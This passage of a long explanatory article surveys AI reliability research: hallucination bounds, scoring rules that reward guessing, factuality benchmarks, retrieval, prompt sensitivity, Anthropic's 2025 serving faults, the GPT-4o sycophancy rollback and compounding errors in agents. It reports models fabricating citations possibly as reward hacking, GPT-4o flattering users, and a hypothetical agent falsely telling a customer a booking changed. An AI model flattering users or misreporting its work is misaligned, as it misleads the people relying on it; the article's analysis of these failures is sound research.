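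error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and δ at zero, the model must get about 19% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the bound falls to about 8%, because the correction for chance is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

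The assumptions behind the bound suit birthdays better than most knowledge. They are that each question has one right answer, that this answer is chosen at random and independently of every other answer, and that it can be written in only one way. But a drug's side effects often resemble those of related drugs, so a model could make a good guess about a drug it had rarely seen. The bound also doesn't account for other sources of falsehood, such as popular misconceptions in the model's training text.

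### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, developers use human ratings, automated scores and worked examples to turn the base model into an assistant. According to Kalai and colleagues, this post-training reduces some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It could also teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give no credit for that answer.

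Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' questions on a 10-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains some false statements.

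They propose putting a confidence threshold, *t*, into the question itself. A right answer still earns 1 and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain.

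| Chance of being right | No penalty | *t* = 0.5 (lose 1) | *t* = 0.75 (lose 3) | *t* = 0.9 (lose 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the main benchmarks should do so with an explicit confidence threshold for answering. If the penalty is hidden, the scores favour cautious models when it is harsh and bold models when it is mild. If the question states the threshold, the same model can do well at every level by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough. They see little use in adding another specialist test of hallucination while the prominent leaderboards still favour guessing.

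OpenAI claims that evaluations motivate developers to build models that guess, though it concedes that they do not directly cause hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct cause. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict which answers people will like. Raters often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so the reward model gives those answers higher scores. If this effect is large, changing the rules of public benchmarks would leave much of the problem unsolved.

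### Objections to the incentive account

It is hard to show that rewards cause fabrication. Naboulsi (2026) tried to do so in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, using 900 questions on law, science and medicine to compare twelve versions of open models, some straight from pretraining and others from later stages. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% to 56.7% with post-training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in the original base models, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer didn't have the same effect, so length alone does not explain the result.

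But Naboulsi did not find the result that would have best supported the incentive account. Post-training did not increase fabrication most where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would. The design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, but the result was the same after three more models raised that chance to 83%. Post-trained models also follow instructions better, so they may invent sources when told to cite them and they have none. Naboulsi's verdict on the incentive account is "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The study also relied on a language model for fact-checking, and only one person validated its judgments.

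Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, only continues text coherently and has no internal representation of what it knows. On this view, a low probability means that a phrase is unusual, not that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge. Better incentives can therefore change how often a model guesses, but can't enable it to identify when it should stop guessing. They propose an external program, the Licensing Oracle, that checks each answer against a structured body of facts and blocks any it can't confirm. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

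That result shows that an external check can work where somebody has already compiled the facts, but there is evidence that information inside the model can help too. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with three sets of questions, some of which were unanswerable. Before a model wrote anything, they compared the scores of its most likely opening for an answer and its most likely opening for an abstention, such as "I don't know". In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

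It also distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, with an average AUC of 0.81. Yet on average the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small set of components, typically about 5% of those in the model. Components in earlier layers pushed towards answering, and later ones counteracted this, often too weakly. A small program that used the activity of these components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model did by default.

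This is a good reply to the claim that a transformer contains no usable signal, but a weaker one about birthdays, because nobody could have answered the study's questions from the same information. Some had no definitive answer, and others came with a passage that left the answer out. Recognising that a question is unanswerable is different from recognising that one has never learned a particular fact. Ackermann and Emanuilov also argue that abstention is just another pattern the model has learned. That may be true, but a user only needs the model to abstain on the right questions.

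A more practical objection is that people may not want a product that abstains. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* predicts that users would quickly leave ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. That is a guess, and users' reactions probably depend on the question. Someone settling a bet may prefer a guess, while a nurse asking about a dose would not. An explicit confidence threshold could differ between those two uses. Kalai and colleagues also note that a model can express uncertainty in other ways, such as by leaving out a doubtful detail or asking what the user meant. Still, even with a new benchmark, a company that competes for users would have a reason to set the threshold low.

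### Wrong answers and abstentions on factuality tests

Accuracy measures only the share of questions answered correctly, so it can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers instead of abstaining. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%.

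SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, leaves open whether better performance on short answers carries over to long ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting wrong labels. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at the time, an F1 of 55.6.

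The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model gets right and the share it gets right among those it attempts. It gives some credit for abstaining, but it can still reward a guess that is probably wrong. If *C* is the share correct and *A* the share attempted, F1 is 2*C*/(1 + *A*). An extra guess raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For a model scoring 55.6, a 28% chance is enough.

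In August 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI began telling models taking *SimpleQA Verified*, its independent version of the test, that there was no penalty for being wrong and that they should give their best guess. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. With it, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction makes sense for comparing how much models have learned, but a buyer can't use the resulting score to judge how often a model would volunteer a false answer. The change also shows that a few sentences in a product's hidden instructions can greatly affect how often it declines to answer.

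AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises errors by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones to give a net score. Its questions cover business, law, health, software and other fields. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the responses that were not correct. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which means that the model answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly (88% of the remaining 46%).

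When AA-Omniscience was new, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best score was 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions can't explain the rise. The table's AA-Omniscience figures are derived from the published scores and rounded.

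| Model | Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | AA-Omniscience | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the new version, but it gives more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. If each wrong answer deducted 3 points, as it would with *t* = 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 points per 100 questions and Fable about 2. Neither model was told of such a penalty, and either might have abstained more if it had been.

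A model with a low hallucination rate can still be of little use for looking things up if it usually declines to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%, which means it gave wrong answers to about 1% of the questions it did not answer correctly. This supports OpenAI's point that a model can recognise its limits without being large.

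### Looking the answer up

Developers can also make a product less dependent on what the model has memorised. In retrieval, the product turns a question into a search and gives the model passages from documents that look relevant, which the model uses to write its answer. These passages may include a birthday that appeared only once in the training data, or not at all.

Web browsing seems to reduce hallucinations a good deal. OpenAI measured hallucination rates on three tests of longer factual answers for models of the GPT-5 generation and slightly older ones. The rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7% with browsing and from 0.8% to 37.7% without it. The second range comes from a separate chart that includes two extra models, so the comparison isn't exact. The lowest rates were almost the same, which suggests that browsing helped most where a model's own knowledge was poor.

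Retrieval can fail at each step. The search may miss the right document or return an outdated one. The model may misread a passage, or add a detail from memory that the passage doesn't contain. It may also cite a real document that doesn't support its claim. Retrieval doesn't prevent mistakes in arithmetic. When a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better than not answering on a test that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

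Two of the question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used resemble a failed search. One pairs a question with a passage that seems relevant but lacks the answer. The other has questions that require several documents, one of which is missing. All ten models tended to answer some of these questions anyway. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the largest products.

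Legal research is a demanding test of retrieval because the tools search real databases of case law and lawyers need exact citations. Naboulsi reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools. Naboulsi also cites a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its academic references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. The two studies tested different tasks, so comparing their results doesn't measure how much retrieval helped. Even with a database of real cases, the legal tools were not dependable, and a lawyer using one still had to open the cases it cited.

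Newer tests treat such errors more severely. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice. It checks each piece of work against the task's source documents and gives no credit if it finds a single material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. A court would treat a brief with one invented precedent in much the same way, but the check depends on having the right documents. If a product's own search missed the controlling case, comparing its answer with the documents it found won't reveal the omission.

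## Errors on easy, reworded or unfamiliar tasks

A lawyer who knows that AI products invent precedents can look up every case they cite. With many other errors, she doesn't know what to check. A model that has just solved a hard problem may fail an easy one, or answer the same question differently when she rewords it. A product may also get worse overnight even though she has changed nothing.

### Hard problems solved and easy ones missed

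People usually assume that somebody who can do a hard task can also do easier ones of the same kind. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models fit this assumption. The 32 models tested dated from 2020 to 2023 and came from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The tasks were additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text edits, such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. Each task came in 15 phrasings, and survey participants, mostly non-experts, rated the difficulty.

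The models did worse on tasks people considered harder, but they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest difficulty. The one clear exception was GPT-4 on science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers cause this by adding harder material to the training data and aiming for higher total scores, which a model can achieve without getting every easy question right. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, add that once models score 90% to 95% on a benchmark, developers usually blame the remaining errors on faulty answer keys and move on to a harder benchmark, which leaves little reason to fix the models' last few mistakes.

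The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest because the study left out models that reason at length before answering and models that use tools. Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, but they picked the examples by hand, so the examples can't show how common the failures are.

Vendrow and colleagues have better evidence. They took questions from fifteen old benchmarks, removed or corrected the faulty ones, and tested models available in January 2025. OpenAI's o1, at its highest reasoning setting, made no errors on ten of the fifteen, including 150 one-step arithmetic problems. This suggests that a strong model can be highly reliable on some kinds of easy task, although zero errors in 150 problems is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. The same model got 5 of 195 questions about ambiguous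 pronouns wrong. More capable models were generally more reliable.

Some of the remaining errors followed patterns that no user would guess. One question asked how many six-seat buses a school needs for 67 classrooms of 66 students. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated that the answer was exactly 737, but then said there is no such thing as a fraction of a bus and rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often when the answer was not prime. Problems about buses usually require rounding up, so the model may have learned to do so without checking whether the division leaves a remainder.

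### What 2026 models still get wrong

A question that spread online in early 2026 shows that a model can miss something obvious. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,145 requests with the same kind of flaw. Each asks for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that a model might use in a calculation. A model passes if it points out the problem and doesn't supply a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models tested, passing 54.8% of the items, and GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%. Both did better than the versions before them, but DeepSeek's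 V4-Pro did worse than the company's older R1, passing 14.4% compared with 23.8%.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the requests until a strong model failed them. The scoring is also strict. GPT-5.5 noticed the problem but went along with the request on another 21.7% of items, and some users would find such an answer adequate. It carried out the whole task on 32.4% of items without objecting.

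Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to salience: the question mentions the distance but not the need to bring the car, so the model focuses on the distance. Models failed more often when a request contained more numbers. When the researchers asked about the underlying facts without the misleading task, models often answered correctly, which suggests they knew the facts but did not apply them. But this follow-up covered cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so it is weaker evidence about cases where the model noticed nothing.

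General-purpose AI products have more trouble with images than with text. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested people and AI models on 85 visual puzzles of 17 types, such as counting the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph or following a tangled rope from one end to the other. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 puzzles and none in 11 of the 17 types. Claude Fable 5 solved 3 puzzles, although it leads many rankings for reasoning and coding.

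The researchers think the models fail because they convert a picture once into a fixed sequence of codes and then reason from those, while a person keeps looking back at the picture. They did not look inside the models to confirm this. They also designed the puzzles around the suspected weakness and gave no credit for near misses, such as a count of 19 instead of 20. Letting models write and run their own image-analysis code raised accuracy substantially, to between 24.7% and 50.6%, but the models often failed to notice when their code had misread a photograph.

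The jagged pattern that Bengio and colleagues described therefore persisted in mid-2026, although simple sums were now mostly safe.

### Wording, format and irrelevant detail

A language model predicts each word from the exact text before it, so two wordings of the same question can produce different answers. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds when the user types "3913 + 92 =". Across the 15 phrasings they tested, models trained to follow instructions were much more consistent than models with only pretraining, but some were still sensitive to wording even on easy tasks.

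*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) shows that newer models still differed widely in how well they coped with small variations in an instruction. It compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score meant to measure this. For instructions that specified a number of words, GPT-5 fell from 96% on ordinary accuracy to 88% on the stricter score, and the open model Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40%. The gap between the two models was therefore about 13 points on ordinary accuracy and 48 on the stricter score.

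Irrelevant details in a question can also cause errors. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring, a detail irrelevant to the answer. The red herring lowered the rate of correct answers by an average of 12.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. The drop was largest on problems the models had rated as easy. This may be partly because accuracy cannot fall on a problem that a model always gets wrong. On problems that a model had solved at least half the time without the red herring, the average drop was 21.4 points.

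In a product, the developer writes much of the surrounding text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash question. With a short template that told it how to structure its reasoning, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. The researchers then placed the same template inside two longer sets of instructions of the kind that commercial products use. The model was right in 6 of 20 trials with one set and in none of 20 with the other. The test used one question and few trials, so the exact rates mean little, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

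A developer who perfects an instruction on its own and then pastes it into a longer prompt has therefore not tested the product. If a colleague later adds a paragraph about tone or refunds, the new prompt is untested too. Customers also vary their wording. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one person who writes "cancel my subscription" and another who writes "end my plan", both expecting the same result.

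### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift means that the inputs a system receives in use differ from its training data. Suppose a factory trains an image classifier to find cracked parts, using photographs from its own production line. The classifier learns whatever separates the photographs of cracked parts from the rest. If workers took most of the pictures of cracked parts on one bench, it may partly learn to recognise the bench.

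New lamps or a new camera would change the photographs but not which parts have cracks. Engineers call this covariate shift. If the factory instead started counting hairline scratches as cracks, the photographs would stay the same but the right answers would change. This is called concept drift.

Covariate shift can lower accuracy even when the classifier is no worse on any type of image. Suppose it is right on 99% of daytime photographs and 80% of night-time ones. If 5% of photographs are taken at night, its overall accuracy is about 98%. If the factory adds a night shift and half the photographs are then taken at night, accuracy falls to 89.5%. The factory can find the cause because it still has the training photographs and can compare them with the new ones in brightness, background or other properties.

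The buyer of a general-purpose product usually can't make this comparison. The training data may include a large part of the public internet, along with books, code and conversations written for the purpose, and leading developers don't publish it. Even with full access, it would be hard to say which inputs count as unfamiliar. A nurse's question may not appear in the data word for word, though thousands of similar questions do. Her question may also combine two familiar subjects in a way nobody has before. Whether either case counts as a shift depends on which similarities the model uses, and its developer may not know which those are.

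Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim of reliability means little unless it specifies the users and inputs it covers. A factory can specify these for a system that processes photographs of its own parts, but the developer of a general-purpose assistant can't specify them for every request.

Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by writing new questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* tested models on published questions, which might have been in their training data, and on new ones written by experts. It found no detectable difference in performance between the two sets. This is mildly reassuring, but the models scored close to full marks on both, which left little room for a difference, and new questions in a standard exam format may still closely resemble old ones. The errors clustered in questions about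 probability and in areas where the science was changing. Errors in the changing areas look like concept drift, since the right answer may have changed after the models were trained.

A more ambitious approach is to invent tasks that resemble nothing in the training data. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles in which 62% of 13,405 recorded human attempts succeeded, in a median time of 2.2 minutes. Leading AI systems scored under 5% when the puzzles came out in 2025. Newer models have scored higher, but it isn't clear how well they handle unfamiliar tasks in general, because developers can train on similar puzzles once the format is public. The car wash question has the same problem. It drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, and a model that answers it correctly next year may have been trained on them.

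### The same request on a different run

The answer may change even if the user types exactly the same words. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains how the company's Claude models choose each word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word. The software then discards the least likely words, typically keeping a set that covers 99% or 99.9% of the total probability, and picks one of the remaining words at random. A different word early in the answer can change the rest of it.

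*Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models that automate assessment in medical education, ran twelve models three times each. Several made no errors on one run and failed outright on another. Many benchmarks test each model only once, and a single run could have placed these models among the best.

Developers can reduce this variation by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the software always picks the most probable word. But this doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round the results of calculations, so the order of the calculations can matter. In bf16, the 16-bit number format Anthropic uses for these probabilities, 257 rounds to 256 under the usual rule, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding 2 at once gives 258. Servers handle many requests together, and the grouping can change the order of the sums inside the model. The resulting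 differences are tiny, but they can change which word the software picks when two are almost equally probable.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude had gotten worse. At first, Anthropic could not tell these complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

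| Fault | Began | What went wrong for users | Models | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same person | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| Faulty selection of likely words | 25 or 26 August | A prompt could work once and fail the next time | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September |

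The first fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long documents. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased the share. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

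The third fault surfaced after engineers fixed an earlier one. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, because two parts of the calculation used different levels of numerical precision and could identify different words as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in the approximate method the software used to find the most probable words quickly. For certain groupings of requests, that method returned completely wrong results. The bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on.

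Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. It had no test for stray foreign characters, and added one afterwards. The misrouting arose in live traffic, where the company did not run its quality tests continuously. The word-selection bug appeared only under particular conditions, so a test could easily miss it. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the damage did not show up in tests that scored only the final answer. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

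The effect would also have been too small for an ordinary benchmark to detect. Suppose a model normally scores 80% on 1,000 questions and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers. Its score falls by about 0.6 points, while chance alone typically moves it by 1.3. Millions of users will still run into a fault that small, and in this case users did so before Anthropic's tests detected it.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

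OpenAI's failure in April 2025 came from a deliberate change to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. On Sunday 27 April the company responded by changing the model's hidden instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

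OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several already used in post-training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

To see how this can happen, suppose (with invented numbers) that an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall if only the main signal counts, but the flattering answer scores higher once users' ratings make up more than a third of the total, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

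OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI went with the evaluation and trial results over the testers' impressions. The trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably helped cause the sycophancy. Users who enjoy being agreed with will rate an answer highly at the time, even if acting on it later turns out badly.

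Changing a model's tone can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 4.9 on general knowledge. OpenAI did not report such a loss for GPT-4o, and its update had different aims. Still, the result is a good reason to repeat accuracy tests after a change meant to affect only tone.

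### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Users who say that a model has got worse may be wrong about what has changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models and reported sharp declines on some tasks, including saying whether a number was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected that all the numbers in the test were prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version that it wasn't, so the March version would get almost full marks and the June version almost none even if neither could work out the answer.

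They raised a similar objection to the programming test. The newer model had begun putting formatting marks around its code, and code counted as a failure if it did not run exactly as delivered. The model's behaviour had changed, but this did not show that it had become worse at programming.

The objection is a good one against the claim that the model had lost ability, but the change can still break a product built on the model. If the product sends the code straight to a program that runs it, the formatting marks will stop the code from running, just as a mistake in the code would. Even an improvement can break a product, for example if a new version of the model adds a helpful explanation where the product's software expects a single number. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that test results may no longer be valid once a prompt, model or tool changes, and that developers should repeat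 the tests for whatever the change affects.

The distinction matters for the repair. If only the behaviour has changed, the developer can often restore the old result by rewording the instructions or removing the formatting marks. If the model can no longer do the task, the developer needs a different model, or the old version if the supplier still offers it.

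## Failures of agents that act over many steps

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent relies on its own answers to decide what to do next. If an agent misreads a file at the third step of a task, it may edit the wrong file at the fourth and report at the tenth that everything is done.

Developers define agents differently. OpenAI stresses that an agent completes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that a language model directs the process and chooses the tools (both quoted in Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026). People use the word both for a program that calls one tool and for one that works towards a goal for hours, but the second has far more chances to go wrong before anyone checks it.

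### Where the loop breaks

An agent works in a loop. The model plans its next step, calls a tool, and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it writes a final answer. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search or a command that edits a file. The model writes the request, and other software carries it out and returns the result as text.

Suppose a car rental company's agent has to move a customer's booking from Friday to Saturday. Each part of the loop can fail.

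| Part of the loop | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Plan | The agent cancels Friday's booking before checking that a car is free on Saturday |
| Call a tool | It searches by surname and changes another customer's booking |
| Read the result | The search times out and returns an empty list, which the agent treats as proof that every car is free |
| Continue or stop | The last request returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that the change has gone through |

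Lassiter and Bent describe MultiCAT-Bench, a benchmark that further divides tool-call errors. A model can be wrong about whether to call a tool, which tool to call, or which arguments to give it (the details of the request, such as a booking number). A response counts as correct only if the model rightly makes no call or gets every tool and argument right. Such strict marking suits agents because a cancellation with one wrong digit can cancel somebody else's booking. The software may then return the same confirmation message as it would for the right booking, so the agent has no sign of the error.

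Users may not see any sign that an agent has made a mistake. OpenAI's researchers have to supervise their agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of work to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

### How small errors add up

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step.

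Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p* < 1, the steps are independent, and a single failure ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *pⁿ*, which falls as *n* grows.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

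An agent that fails at one step in a hundred will usually fail a 100-step task. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets it take ten times as many steps with about the same chance of success.

Real agents can sometimes recover from a mistake. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but notices and fixes 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

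Checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgment in autonomous systems, cites evidence that asking models to reconsider their answers can lead them to change correct ones to wrong ones. If a review fixed half of an agent's mistakes but made 1% of its correct steps wrong, success per step would fall from 99% to about 98.5%, and the agent would complete 22% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

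Steps are also rarely independent. An agent might make no mistakes on nine tasks in ten but get 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. It would still get 99% of steps right on average, yet it would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks, because all its mistakes fall in the same few tasks.

Dependence between errors can also make an agent less reliable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments in which earlier errors raised the error rate at later steps in models that answer without reasoning first. When Qwen3 did reason first, it was still fairly accurate at the hundredth turn. A higher error rate makes no difference if the first mistake has already ruined the task, but if that mistake can still be repaired, the agent is more likely to make another while repairing it.

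It isn't even clear what counts as a step, since one agent may do with a single command what another does with five.

### Measuring tasks in human time

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person rather than by counting steps. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that an agent completes at a given success rate. GPT-4's 50% horizon is about four minutes, so it should succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a professional four minutes.

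METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the agent six times on each task, fits a curve that predicts success from task length, and finds the length at which predicted success is 50% or 80%.

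A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent can work. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. The human times are those of somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, so an employee who knows the code might need much less time.

The human times are less reliable than they seem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR could not get valid timings for 29% of the 228 tasks in its current suite and used an expert's value instead. They also found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

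### The gap between 50% and 80%

Users usually need an agent to succeed more than half the time, so their tasks must be shorter than those it completes half the time. How much shorter depends on how the chance of failure grows as tasks get longer.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer, which is that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human work. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

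success rate = 0.5^(*t*/*T*)

Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives *t*/*T* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception to this pattern. On METR's original suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would therefore predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the measured 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

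| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
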